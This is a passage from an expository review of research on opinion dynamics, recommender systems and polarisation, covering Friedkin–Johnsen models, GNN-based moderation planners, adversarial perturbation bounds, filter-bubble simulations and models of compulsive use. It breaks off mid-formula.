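In this model, adding or cutting links cannot change the average expressed opinion. In *Network disruption*, Chen and Rácz (2020) proved that this average equals the average inner opinion whenever influence along each link is the same in both directions. Each column of $(L+I)^{-1}$ sums to 1, so each person's inner opinion has a total weight of 1 across the network, however many friends that person has. This also limits what targeting can achieve, because changing one person's inner opinion by a given amount moves the average by the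 same amount whoever the person is. The rule fails when a person's expressed opinion is fixed, as in the last row of the table, because that person still influences others but no longer responds to them. It can also fail where influence runs one way, as it does from a news outlet to its followers.

### What new links do to polarisation

A platform has direct control over some of the links in $L$, since it suggests friends and decides whose posts people see. Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, worked out how a new link changes "conflict", their name for disagreement plus polarisation. They measure polarisation around the average opinion and add it up over everyone instead of averaging it. For a new link of strength 1 between $i$ and $j$, the change is

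$$\Delta = -\,\frac{(z_i - z_j)^2}{1 + d_{ij}}$$

where $d_{ij}$ measures how far apart the two people are in the network. In the chain, A and C differ by 1 and $d_{ij}$ is also 1, so a link between them reduces conflict by 0.5. The table agrees. In the original chain, summed polarisation is 0.5 and disagreement is 0.5, and with the new link they are 0.125 and 0.375.

Since the change can never be positive, no new friendship can increase conflict in this model. A friendship between two people who already express the same opinion leaves it unchanged. In this model, then, a recommender that connects only like-minded people doesn't make conflict worse, but it misses a chance to reduce it. Wang and Kleinberg also compared 13 link recommendation algorithms on real social networks and found that some, but not all, of the more accurate ones were better at reducing conflict.

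That conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that contact always pulls people's opinions together, so it leaves out people who become more hostile when they read an opponent's posts. It also lets a new link add influence without weakening any other link, whereas on a real feed a new friend's posts displace other people's. The theorem covers only the sum of polarisation and disagreement, so it allows polarisation to rise if disagreement falls by at least as much.

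*Optimizing Social Network Interventions via Hypergradient-Based Recommender System Design* (Kühne, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender that adjusts the strength of links, for example by showing users more of one account's posts and less of another's. The method contains no GNN. It calculates the hypergradient, which is how much a small change in each link would affect an objective, such as the polarisation index, once everybody's opinions had settled again. It then moves all the links slightly in the direction that improves the objective, finds the new equilibrium and repeats. Each round requires solving only two systems of linear equations, which keeps the amount of computation low even on very large networks.

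A two-person network shows why the calculation has to include people's responses. Disagreement is the squared difference between their expressed opinions multiplied by the strength of their link. With inner opinions of 1 and 0 and a link of strength 1, the expressed opinions are 2/3 and 1/3, and disagreement is 0.111. Weakening the link to 0.8 raises disagreement to 0.118, because the two people's opinions move further apart when they have less contact. Strengthening it to 1.2 lowers disagreement to 0.104. An earlier method by Uthsav Chitra and Christopher Musco adjusts links as if opinions were fixed, so it would weaken this link and increase disagreement. On a network of 553 Reddit users, with each user's total link strength held constant, the earlier method without its optional correction raised both polarisation and disagreement by more than 40 per cent. The hypergradient method lowered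 both by more than 20 per cent, mainly by strengthening links between people on opposite sides of the average opinion.

The largest test used a network of just over three million nodes, in which scientific articles stood in for users and citations for the links between them. Kühne and colleagues gave each article an opinion of +1 or −1 at random. They added a neutral news agency and used the recommender to set how much of the agency's content each user saw, within a fixed budget. Polarisation fell by 38.6 per cent, and the calculation took about 11 minutes. The test shows that the method can handle a network of that size, but provides no evidence about how a news agency would affect readers.

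### How GNNs choose whom to influence

Other researchers keep the links fixed and study which people to influence. In 2017 Antonis Matakos, Evimaria Terzi and Panayiotis Tsaparas asked how to choose a fixed number of people so that holding their expressed opinions at 0 reduces the polarisation index the most. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time.

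The usual substitute is a greedy method. It tries holding each person at 0 in turn, calculates the new equilibrium, and picks the person who lowers the index most, then repeats this to find the next person. Choosing 50 people out of 5,000 requires calculating the equilibrium almost 250,000 times.

In *Opinion Depolarization in Social Networks using GNNs*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) replaced these trials with GNN predictions. Their program, GNN-GreedyExt, uses a graph convolutional network (GCN), a simple kind of GNN that weights neighbours by their degrees, as LightGCN does. Its two layers cover people up to two links away. A final step uses each person's embedding to estimate how much the index would fall if that person's expressed opinion were 0. The program picks the person with the highest estimate, calculates the new equilibrium once, and repeats.

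To train the GNN, Mylonas and Spyropoulos generated 128 artificial networks of 1,000 people, each split into two camps with inner opinions of +1 and −1. The researchers calculated the true fall in the index for each person, and the GNN learned to predict it from the inner and expressed opinions in the network. More elaborate designs did no better in early tests, probably because two links are enough to tell whether somebody is in a highly polarised part of the network.

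On three real networks, GNN-GreedyExt reduced polarisation almost exactly as much as the greedy method did, and by more than choosing people at random or choosing those with the most extreme opinions. Choosing 50 people in a network of 5,000 Twitter users took 154 seconds, compared with 2,571 for the greedy method. On a network of 2,766 bloggers, GNN-GreedyExt was about ten times faster. These results show only that the GNN is a good substitute for a slower calculation. If the Friedkin–Johnsen model does not accurately describe how people's opinions change, GNN-GreedyExt will reproduce its errors.

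A later program, *PACIFIER* (Liao, Zhang and Zhou, 2026), works on much larger networks. Its GNN, which is similar to GraphSAGE, was trained on artificial networks of at most 50 people and then applied to 15 Twitter networks, the largest with 155,599 users. PACIFIER plans a whole sequence of people to moderate without recalculating anyone's opinion along the way. Moderating people does not change the links between them, so each node carries a mark that records whether the program has already picked that person. Without the mark, results for one version were 29 to 36 per cent worse.

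Liao and colleagues score a sequence by the average polarisation remaining after each pick, so early reductions count for more. When PACIFIER held expressed opinions at 0, its score on the Twitter networks was 21 per cent better than that of PageRank, a standard measure of how central a node is. Its advantage was much smaller when it changed inner opinions instead, and an older mathematical method beat it at that task by about 7 per cent on the ten networks small enough for both. On artificial networks of 400 to 500 people, PACIFIER was about 600 times faster than the greedy method. It took 89 seconds on the largest Twitter network on a single desktop computer.

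In the same tests, GNN-GreedyExt did consistently worse than PACIFIER. But Liao and colleagues had retrained it on their own small networks, so the comparison does not show how the original version, trained on networks of 1,000 people, would have performed.

GNNs can also plan who should receive accurate information. Muppasani, Nag and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Planning Strategies for Dynamic Opinion Networks*, used a model without fixed inner opinions. When person $k$ passes information to person $i$, the recipient's opinion $x_i$ becomes

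$$x_i + \mu_{ik}\,(x_k - x_i)$$

where $\mu_{ik}$ is the recipient's trust in the sender. If someone at 0.5 hears from a misinformed neighbour at −1 and trusts that neighbour fully, their opinion drops to −1. With a trust of 0.4 it drops to −0.1. At every step, misinformed people pass their opinion on to their neighbours, while the planner picks a few of those neighbours to receive accurate information from a trusted source. People whose opinion has risen far enough stop taking part in the spread.

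One group of planners learned by trial and error, with a reward for keeping misinformation contained. A GCN trained this way on networks of ten people did well on networks of 50. In a version with full trust and one recipient of accurate information per step, its best result was 16 per cent of people misinformed. The best planner with an image-recognition design, which had trained on 50-person networks, left 19 per cent misinformed. With three recipients per step, both left about 6 per cent misinformed, so the choice of planner mattered much less. On a Facebook network of 250 people, the best GCN planner left 45 per cent misinformed with one recipient per step and 16 per cent with five. Muppasani and colleagues simulated the spread in every case because they could find no data on how opinions had really spread through such networks. They also acknowledge that an adversary could misuse the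 method.

The oldest problem of this kind is influence maximisation, which comes from marketing and means finding the people to recruit first so that as many others as possible follow. In one standard version, each person adopts a product once the combined influence of neighbours who already use it reaches that person's threshold. For example, somebody with a threshold of 0.5 would adopt the product after two neighbours with an influence of 0.3 each had done so.

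*Dynamic Gradient Influencing for Viral Marketing Using Graph Neural Networks* (Sharma and Singh, 2025) replaced these assumed thresholds with a GNN that learns from data who adopts a product. The program then looks for the fewest changes needed to reach a target number of adopters. It can link adopters to non-adopters, as a referral scheme does, or have adopters take up related products. On three real networks, it needed 24 per cent fewer changes on average than competing methods.

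But the GNN's predictions also determine who counts as an adopter after each change, so the program succeeds whenever it changes a prediction. This is very similar to an adversarial attack, in which an attacker looks for small changes to the input that make a model give the wrong answer. Some of the predicted adopters might therefore be customers who would not adopt in reality.

### Reversing the objective

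Each of these programs searches for changes that improve a number chosen by whoever runs it. The method of Kühne and colleagues accepts any objective that changes smoothly with opinions and links. The mathematics is dual-use in the clearest sense because reversing the sign of the polarisation index would make the same program search for ways to increase polarisation.

Two groups studied the reversed problem in 2020, before most of the GNN work. Both had in mind campaigns that set out to create discord instead of winning support for one side. Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, consider a network in which everyone starts out in agreement and an adversary then changes people's inner opinions. The adversary's budget is a cap, $R^2$, on the sum of the squared changes. The largest possible total of polarisation and disagreement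 is then

$$\frac{R^2}{1+\lambda_2}$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$. This number is close to zero when only a few links connect two large groups, and it increases as the network becomes better connected. In the three-person chain $\lambda_2$ is 1, and with the extra link between A and C it is 3. The inner opinions +1, 0 and −1 use up a budget of 2, so the maximum is 1 for the chain and 0.5 with the extra link. Those are exactly the totals in the example, which means that its inner opinions were already the worst possible case for that budget.

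The formula connects this work to homophily. A network of two groups with few links between them is the easiest to divide, and adding links within each group helps little. For a given total strength of links, the most resistant network is one in which everybody has an equally strong link to everybody else. Gaitonde and colleagues show that the same mathematics can also help a defender work out efficiently which people to protect most, for instance through education about fake news, when protection is limited.

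Chen and Rácz instead limit how many people an adversary can control. They score opinions from 0 to 1 and, like Wang and Kleinberg, measure polarisation as a sum around the average opinion. An adversary who takes over $k$ accounts can raise this sum by at most $3k$, because each person's inner opinion has a total weight of 1 across everyone's expressed opinions. Changing $k$ inner opinions therefore moves the expressed opinions by at most $k$ in total.

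In their test on a network of 548 Twitter users, changing 20 accounts raised polarisation about eightfold, from 0.29 to 2.34. The bound would have allowed an increase of 60. The multiple is so large partly because the users agreed closely to begin with. The standard deviation of their opinions grew from about 0.02 to about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most users' opinions were still close together.

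Neither group used a GNN. A GNN could make the search faster, as it does for moderation, and the training need not change much. Liao and colleagues reward PACIFIER with the negative of the polarisation that remains, so reversing the sign would train it to increase polarisation instead. The actions available to the program also matter, because a planner that can only hold people at neutral has little scope to divide them, whatever its reward.

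### How realistic the assumptions are

Most of these methods require everyone's opinion as an input. *Sublinear-Time Opinion Estimation in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* (2024) treats inner opinions as private, which is closer to what anyone trying to influence a real network would face. Mylonas and Spyropoulos had to guess each Twitter user's opinion from the party whose politicians the user followed most. Users who followed mainly left-wing politicians got +1 and everyone else got −1, so no one could be classed as a moderate. Liao and colleagues gave everyone in a camp the same opinion and left noisy or missing data to future work.

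An adversary's lack of data on people's opinions may offer a network only limited protection. *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* (Tu, Neumann and Gionis, 2023) compares simulated adversaries who know everybody's opinion with others who know only the graph. On the larger networks, complete information increased the disagreement an adversary could cause by a factor of at most 1.4. The gap tended to be wider where inner opinions varied more, so the finding is most relevant to topics on which people still largely agree. Tu and colleagues suggest that such results could guide policy on what network data platforms may share.

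They also doubt that an adversary could change people's opinions at will. The same doubt applies to the programs that reduce polarisation. GNN-GreedyExt identifies the people who would help most by moderating their opinions, but Mylonas and Spyropoulos leave open how to persuade them. These people could be the hardest to persuade, especially if they are politicians or committed activists with thousands of followers. If only half of those selected cooperated, a different selection might have worked better.

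The model also assumes that inner opinions never change, so every intervention is temporary. In the three-person chain, once A is free to respond again, the expressed opinions return to 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Gaitonde and colleagues also consider a case in which the effect lasts, because the opinions people express in one period become their inner opinions in the next, as might happen between elections. Suppose A's expressed opinion stays at 0 for one period, so that the three begin the next with inner opinions of 0, −0.2 and −0.6. Without further intervention, they gradually converge on the average, −0.27. If nobody had intervened, they would have converged on 0. Whether a brief intervention has a permanent effect therefore depends on how quickly expressed opinions become inner opinions, which the model does not specify.

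The networks used for testing are small or artificial compared with a large platform. PACIFIER's largest has less than a thousandth as many users as VK's graph. One of the three "social networks" on which Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested their program consists of 105 political books, linked if the same customers often bought them. In another, a network of bloggers, the researchers assigned each person's opinion according to which of two communities they belonged to. Their Twitter network has a polarisation index of only 0.011, even though its users have inner opinions at the extremes. Mylonas and Spyropoulos attribute this to its many links. The average user has about 80, and in this model people with many links give very little weight to their own inner opinion. Real people with 80 contacts may well give theirs more weight.

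None of these studies tested its method on people, though the model has some experimental support. Wang and Kleinberg chose it partly because it was the only model of opinion dynamics whose predictions had been confirmed by a sustained series of experiments with human subjects. In *Dynamics of opinion polarization*, Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2022) also call it one of the few validated models, but note that the validation was in small and medium-sized groups. People in a small group can hear and answer each other directly, whereas on a platform a ranking system determines which posts they see, and many users rarely post. A model that works for a discussion group may therefore not predict what happens on a feed.

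## Models and simulations of narrowing and segregation

A recommender might divide people even if nobody intends it to, because it is good at predicting what each person will accept. Researchers have studied this possibility with proofs, records of past behaviour and simulated populations. Several studies compare a GNN with a simpler recommender, which gives a rough idea of how much message passing adds.

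### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 papers for *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and found that "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" are often used interchangeably. They define a filter bubble as affecting one person, whose recommendations come to match what that person already likes or believes, and an echo chamber as affecting a group, whose members reinforce each other's opinions or choices. A study might measure a filter bubble by counting how many of a person's recommendations come from one part of the catalogue, and an echo chamber by calculating how closely people's opinions match those of the accounts they follow.

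Narrowing and segregation both differ from homogenisation, in which different people's choices become more alike. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) presents a model in which people learn from recommendations about items they would not otherwise have considered. In this model, each person explores more widely, but different people's choices converge.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, ran a simulation based on the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers. They retrained each recommender at intervals on the purchases it had helped to produce. Individual customers bought a wider range of products, but total demand became concentrated on fewer of them. A study of the same simulation could therefore find that recommenders increase variety or reduce it, depending on whether it measures individual purchases or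 total demand.

### A test for polarising recommenders

*Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012) defines when a recommender polarises someone. In its model, people own red and blue books, which stand for two sides of an issue, and a person's opinion is the share of their books that are red. A recommender polarises someone whose books are 70 per cent red when more than 70 per cent of the recommendations they accept are red, because only then does their share of red books rise. The same rule applies in reverse to people with mostly blue books.

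The three algorithms studied use random walks through the graph of people and books. A walk goes from a person to one of their books, then to another owner of that book, then to one of that owner's books.

- **SimpleSALSA** takes one walk and recommends the book where it ends.
- **SimplePPR** takes a very large number of walks and recommends the book where most of them end.
- **SimpleICF** picks one of the person's books at random, takes many walks from that book, and recommends the book where most of them end.

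The outcome also depends on how people respond to recommendations. An unbiased person is equally likely to accept a red or a blue book. A biased person whose books are 70 per cent red accepts a red recommendation 70 per cent of the time and a blue one 30 per cent. This rule models biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence that supports one's view and scrutinise evidence against it. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated it in experiments published in 1979, in which people's views became more extreme after they read the same inconclusive evidence.

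Dandekar and colleagues proved that in very large networks SimplePPR is polarising whether or not people are biased, while the other two are polarising only for biased people. The table shows what their model gives for a person whose books are 70 per cent red, in a population whose tastes are spread evenly from all blue to all red.

| Algorithm | Red share of accepted books, unbiased person | Red share of accepted books, biased person |
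|---|---|---|
| SimpleSALSA | 57% | 75% |
| SimpleICF | 70% | 84% |
| SimplePPR | 100% | 100% |

SimpleSALSA recommends the book where a single walk ends. This is a red book only 57 per cent of the time, because people who own red books usually own some blue ones too, so SimpleSALSA makes an unbiased person more moderate. SimplePPR runs many walks and recommends the book where they end most often. Each red book is a slightly more likely end point than each blue book, so after enough walks SimplePPR always recommends a red one.

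None of the three is a GNN, so the link to GNNs is unknown. The reasoning is still relevant because LightGCN also sums contributions along paths from users to items and back, and platforms generally show the highest-scoring items. Items in a real catalogue also differ in popularity and quality, so the effect would probably be weaker there than in a model where only colour matters.

Biased assimilation also changes what happens when people influence each other directly. Dandekar and colleagues proved that repeated averaging of neighbours' opinions never increases disagreement across a network's links, however strong the homophily. They then gave people a bias $b$. If opinions run from 0 to 1, and a person with opinion $x$ has neighbours with an average opinion of $s$, the person's next opinion is

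$$x' = \frac{x^b s}{x^b s + (1-x)^b (1-s)}$$

This version gives no extra weight to the person's existing opinion. Suppose $x$ is 0.7 and $s$ is 0.5, so the neighbours favour neither side. With no bias, the person moves to 0.5. With $b$ at 1, the person stays at 0.7, and with $b$ at 2, the person moves to 0.84.

In a network of two equal and opposed groups, a bias $b$ of 1 or more eventually drives everyone to an extreme. If people have $h$ times as many links within their own group as to the other group, the groups reach agreement when $b$ is below $2/(h+1)$. Between that threshold and 1, they settle on different opinions. When $h = 3$, for example, agreement requires a bias below 0.5. In this model, homophily makes agreement harder to reach, but it doesn't push people to the extremes unless they are also biased.

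### Friend suggestions in divided networks

Friend suggestions change the network, which may affect later suggestions. In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) simulated this process in networks of 400 users and about 5,500 links. They varied the starting homophily, which in their model is the chance that a user takes on their community's opinion. They also varied modularity, the extent to which links stay inside communities. A network can therefore have closed communities whose members hold different opinions, or like-minded communities with many links between them.

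When a simulated user accepts a suggestion, they follow the new account and unfollow one of their existing accounts at random, to represent limited attention. Opinions change by one of two rules. Under "bounded confidence", a user moves a fifth of the way towards another user's opinion if their opinions differ by less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise ignores it. Under the other rule, users try to work out whether a factual statement is true by sharing the results of experiments.

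Cinus and colleagues tested four recommenders, none of which was a GNN. One used shared connections, two used random walks (personalised PageRank and SALSA), and one deliberately matched people with similar opinions. They measured echo chambers by the correlation between each user's opinion and the average opinion of the accounts that user follows. All four recommenders raised this correlation when homophily was high and the communities still had many links between them. In networks already split into separate communities, personalised PageRank and SALSA often lowered it, because they can suggest distant accounts. When homophily and modularity were both near their maximum settings, personalised PageRank made almost no difference.

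A second measure, the random walk controversy score, is high when a random walk through the network tends to stay among people on one side of the opinion scale. By this measure, the two random-walk recommenders increased separation from almost every starting point, while the one based on shared connections usually reduced it slightly. So a recommender can connect people with neighbours who hold different opinions while making it harder to cross between the two sides of the wider network.

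The size of the effects depends heavily on what users do. In a homophilic network with weakly separated communities, personalised PageRank raised the correlation by 0.08 under bounded confidence. When users were instead more likely to drop accounts they disagreed with, it rose by 0.76. Under the fact-finding rule, the corresponding increases were 0.02 and 0.42.

The baseline is also a problem, because simulated users change their links only when they accept a recommendation, so the network never changes in the runs without a recommender. Comparing a changing network with a fixed one doesn't show whether algorithmic suggestions are worse than the friendships people would have made by themselves, or how much of the rise comes from unfollowing alone.

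*Link recommendations* (2022) shows that the balance between groups matters too. Personalised PageRank mainly increased links to the majority when the majority and minority were equally homophilic, but it could increase links within the minority when the minority was more homophilic. In the same study, node2vec, which learns embeddings from random walks without message passing, slowly added links within the minority, possibly because its embeddings had already separated the groups into clusters.

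### Whether message passing makes recommendations narrower

The clearest comparison comes from *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025), which uses real datasets of Gowalla check-ins, Amazon books and MovieLens films. The researchers used the Louvain algorithm to divide the users and items in each dataset into communities with many links inside them and few between them. They then calculated what share of each user's top 20 recommendations came from the user's own community.

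On Gowalla, 78 per cent of the items in users' histories belonged to the user's own community, as did 81 per cent of the items the researchers set aside to test the predictions and about 90 per cent of the recommendations. Recommendations were therefore narrower than users' behaviour in the test data by about nine percentage points, but most of the concentration was already in the behaviour.

One of the recommenders was matrix factorisation, which is essentially LightGCN without message passing, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of message passing. The table shows the average share of recommendations from the user's own community, including results for two remedies.

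| Data set | Matrix factorisation | LightGCN | LightGCN, reordered list | LightGCN with CD-CGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 90.4% | 90.9% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| Amazon books | 77.6% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| MovieLens | 59.2% | 65.1% | 61.9% | 59.4% |

Message passing increased narrowness by between half a percentage point and six points, but LightGCN was also considerably more accurate, finding about a third more of the relevant items on each data set. Another GNN, DGCF, was slightly less narrow than matrix factorisation on Gowalla. This is direct evidence about GNNs, and it suggests that most of the narrowing comes from learning from people's past choices, with or without a graph model.

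The models differed more clearly during training. LightGCN recommended about 90 per cent own-community items on Gowalla from the start, while matrix factorisation approached that level gradually. This is probably because message passing makes the embeddings of connected users and items similar even before the model has learned much about anyone's preferences.

Users whose histories were mostly within one community generally got recommendations even narrower than those histories, while users who had explored most widely got recommendations about five points broader than theirs.

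Tang and colleagues argue that repeated rounds of recommendation would make the communities drift further apart, but they measured recommendations at only one point in time. The communities also have no inherent political meaning. Gowalla users checked in at physical places, so some of its communities may simply be cities, and recommending a café in the user's own city would do little or no harm.

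### A GNN and a network that change together

Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, simulate the feedback between recommendations and user behaviour. Their simulated users post on 30 topics, read and share posts, and follow each other. A graph attention network recommends posts and retrains every five steps on the latest interactions and links, so its recommendations affect the data it later learns from.

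The probability that one user follows another is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(-1+2\,\text{sim}+e_{ij})}}$$

where sim measures how similar their interests are and $e_{ij}$ is their past engagement with each other, from 0 to 1. Without past engagement, two people with a similarity of 0.9 connect with a probability of 69 per cent, and two with a similarity of 0.2 with a probability of 35 per cent. Homophily is therefore built in. When Koley and Digrajkar switched it off, clustering fell almost to the level without a recommender.

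The researchers tuned the simulation to data from Mastodon, a network of independently run communities, and compared it with samples of 500 users from the social network Bluesky. Measures such as clustering, path length and user retention differed from the real values by about 3 to 6 per cent. In a separate test, they tuned the simulation to Bluesky data from the first half of 2024 and used it to predict the second half, with errors of about 9 to 15 per cent. These comparisons show that the simulated network resembles a real one, but not that the simulated users respond to recommendations as real people do.

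The main experiments used 100 users and 18 configurations, which varied when the recommender started, how many users were enthusiastic posters, and how widely users explored. Networks with recommendations became denser and more clustered than networks without them. Starting the recommender at step 40 instead of step 10 reduced transitivity, the tendency of a user's friends to be friends with each other, from 0.27 to 0.24. The variety of content rose by 9 per cent, and engagement differed by less than 8 per cent. (One sentence in the abstract implies that the earlier start reduced transitivity, but the detailed results show the opposite.)

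Koley and Digrajkar attribute 58 per cent of the timing effect to cross-group links that users had formed before the recommender started. These links tended to survive afterwards. If they are right, a new platform could reduce clustering by starting with a chronological feed and adding recommendations once users have made their own connections.

The experiment ended at step 50, however, so the late group had only 10 steps of recommendations and the early group had 40. Koley and Digrajkar estimate that this difference in exposure explains only 15 per cent of the effect. But they also report that the simulation takes about 80 steps to settle, so the gap might have narrowed if the experiment had continued. The effect also shrank from 10 per cent with 100 users to 6 per cent with 5,000, and at 10,000 it was no longer statistically significant. Giving users more realistic variation in how often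 they post reduced the effect from 10 to 7 per cent.

The GNN made little difference to this result. The late start reduced transitivity by 10 per cent with the GNN and by 9 per cent with a recommender that used no graph and only matched users' interests to the topics of posts. As with LightGCN, the GNN's main advantage was that it predicted interactions more accurately. It also produced slightly higher engagement.

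### Technical remedies

Tang and colleagues' remedy, CD-CGCN, trains the recommender against a second model that predicts the community from each embedding. Before each prediction, an extra round of message passing gives more weight to edges within a community, which brings out the community information in the embedding. Training optimises the recommender to rank items well and to make the second model's predictions fail. It also uses more items from the user's own community as negative examples, which lowers their scores.

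The final score combines the new and original models' scores, giving more weight to the new model for users whose histories are concentrated in one community. On Amazon books, CD-CGCN reduced LightGCN's own-community share from 81 to 74 per cent and raised the share of relevant items found from 4.2 to 4.5 per cent. Using the new model's scores alone reduced the own-community share to 62 per cent, but accuracy fell slightly below the original LightGCN's.

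A much simpler method did almost as well on the same data. Reordering LightGCN's list to penalise communities that already had many items in it also brought the share down to 74 per cent. This required no retraining and lost almost no accuracy, so a platform could easily make its recommendations somewhat more varied.

Removing group information from a GNN can have unexpected results. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Bias Analysis in Graph-Based Personalization Systems* (Ahire, Correia and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain GNN with two fairness-aware versions on data from Pokec, a Slovak social network. FairGNN trains against a second model trained to predict a protected attribute, much as CD-CGCN does with communities. FairVGNN hides features correlated with the attribute.

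In one data set of about 68,000 users, the protected attribute was whether people lived in the capital region, and 95 per cent of friendships were between people in the same group. Ahire and colleagues linked users who had similar embeddings. With the plain GNN, only 56 per cent of these links joined people in the same group, compared with 83 per cent for FairGNN and 89 per cent for FairVGNN. The researchers suggest that the fairness-aware methods have to track the groups in order to hide them.

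Given the sizes of the two groups, random matching would produce about 55 per cent, so the plain GNN's embeddings reflected almost none of the regional divide. Message passing therefore does not always reproduce a graph's homophily, though this model may simply have learned very little. It was trained to predict whether users worked in a particular field and was right 67 per cent of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right about 68 per cent of the time. In the second data set, where the attribute was gender and friendships were more mixed, all three models gave about 55 per cent. The researchers also ran each model only three times, too few for their statistical test to detect a difference, however large.

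*Networked Inequality* (2023) examines a "rich get richer" effect in which GNN friend suggestions favour people who already have many connections within their own group. A system that recommends equally across groups could still concentrate attention on a few members of each.

Other remedies base recommendations on people's opinions. Cinus and colleagues found in simulations that suggesting people with different opinions to users might reduce echo chambers. Biased assimilation could undermine this approach, because users may reject the suggestions or become more extreme. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* adds that consuming more varied items does not always leave people better off, so variety alone is a poor measure of success.

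### Why the simulations disagree

Some disagreements come from the definition of a filter bubble. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) defines it by how much people with different tastes diverge in what they consume. Recommenders that learned from past consumption weakened the filter bubble compared with no recommender, because they pushed everyone towards mainstream genres. Recommenders with accurate information about genres strengthened it. By this definition, a system that served everyone's tastes perfectly would count as creating a stronger filter bubble than one that served them badly.

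Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, likewise report that findings about echo chambers depend strongly on whether researchers measure exposure, network structure or attitudes. The selection of studies may also affect the findings. The systematic review *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (2023) found only two studies that reported no evidence of a filter bubble, but in several of the papers it covers, the researchers were trying to build a remedy and so had reason to expect a problem.

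Another difficulty is separating what a recommender does from what people would have done anyway. Perez, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution*, distinguish "choice homophily", which comes from people's own tendencies, from "induced homophily", which comes from the network and its algorithms. For one pair of groups considered alone, their model gives the rate of new contacts at time $t$ as

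$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_k < t} \alpha\, e^{-\beta(t-t_k)}$$

The constant $\mu$ represents people's own tendency to interact. Each past contact, at time $t_k$, raises the rate by an amount $\alpha$, which can depend on the scores of a link prediction model. This increase fades at a speed set by $\beta$.

Perez and colleagues also recommend measuring current rates instead of counting all past contacts. Suppose 900 of a network's first 1,000 contacts were within groups, and the platform then changes its recommender so that half of new contacts are between groups. After another 1,000 contacts, the cumulative share within groups is still 70 per cent, although the current share is 50. A study that used the cumulative figure would greatly understate the change. The model assumes that people's own tendencies stay constant, so if a recommender gradually altered whom people wanted to meet, the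 model could not represent this as a change in choice.

Every simulation needs assumptions of this kind about people. Pappalardo and colleagues warn that such studies may not reflect real behaviour and are poorly suited to finding unexpected effects. Dandekar and colleagues prove that a recommender can polarise even unbiased people, but whether a platform's recommender does so depends on its catalogue and its users. Koley and Digrajkar's simulated users have interests but no political opinions, so more clustering among them is not evidence of more extreme views. In Cinus and colleagues' simulations, the result depended most on whether people unfollow those they disagree with, which researchers can learn only by studying real users.

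## Experiments on compulsive use and well-being

Tuning a recommender for engagement benefits users if people spend more time on the things they like. Economists have questioned this assumption with models of how people use social media. They and other researchers have also run experiments in which thousands of people left an app, limited their time on it or saw an altered feed.

These experiments can help to separate three questions that public debate often merges: whether an app as a whole causes compulsive use, whether its recommender does, and whether a GNN inside the recommender does. Messages, notifications and friends who expect a reply can also draw people to an app, so evidence that the app causes compulsive use is not necessarily evidence that its recommender does. The link to GNNs is unknown for every experiment described here.

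### Why longer sessions can mean less satisfied users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that wants to please its users but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and cannot tell whether the guest wants more or wants the bowl taken away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and treat the deliberate side's preferences as what the user really wants. After each post or video, the user moves on to the next one by impulse with probability $p$, which the researchers call the content's "moreishness". Each item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average to the deliberate side until that side loses interest, and it stays interested after each item with probability $q$. For every item, the user also gives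 up $W$, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, the user gains $\bar{v}-W$ per item. In the second, the user has had enough but continues on impulse for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, losing $W$ on each. The expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

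The user can foresee this and stays away if $S$ would be negative. The table shows the results for $W = 1$, $\bar{v} = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$.

| Moreishness ($p$) | Expected items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

As the content becomes more moreish, sessions grow by half while the user's benefit falls to zero. The user then abruptly quits the platform, or goes "cold turkey". The platform cannot foresee this from session length, because better content also lengthens sessions. If $p$ stayed at 0 and the user's interest lasted longer, a session of 14 items would bring a benefit of 7 instead of 1.

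Moreish content can also be good for users. Suppose it is more enjoyable, so that $\bar{v}$ rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in $p$. The benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as $p$ increases to 0.5, and then falls. But a platform that maximised session length would raise $p$ to about 0.9, where the benefit is again zero.

Users in this model predict their own impulses correctly, so they never keep returning to a platform that makes them worse off on average. Real users who underestimate how long they will stay could keep returning to such a platform.

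### Why advertising can reward harmful content

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, reach a similar conclusion without any inner conflict, by looking at how the platform makes money. A user in their model chooses an amount of time $t$ to get the most out of

$$u(t,h) - w(1+a)\,t$$

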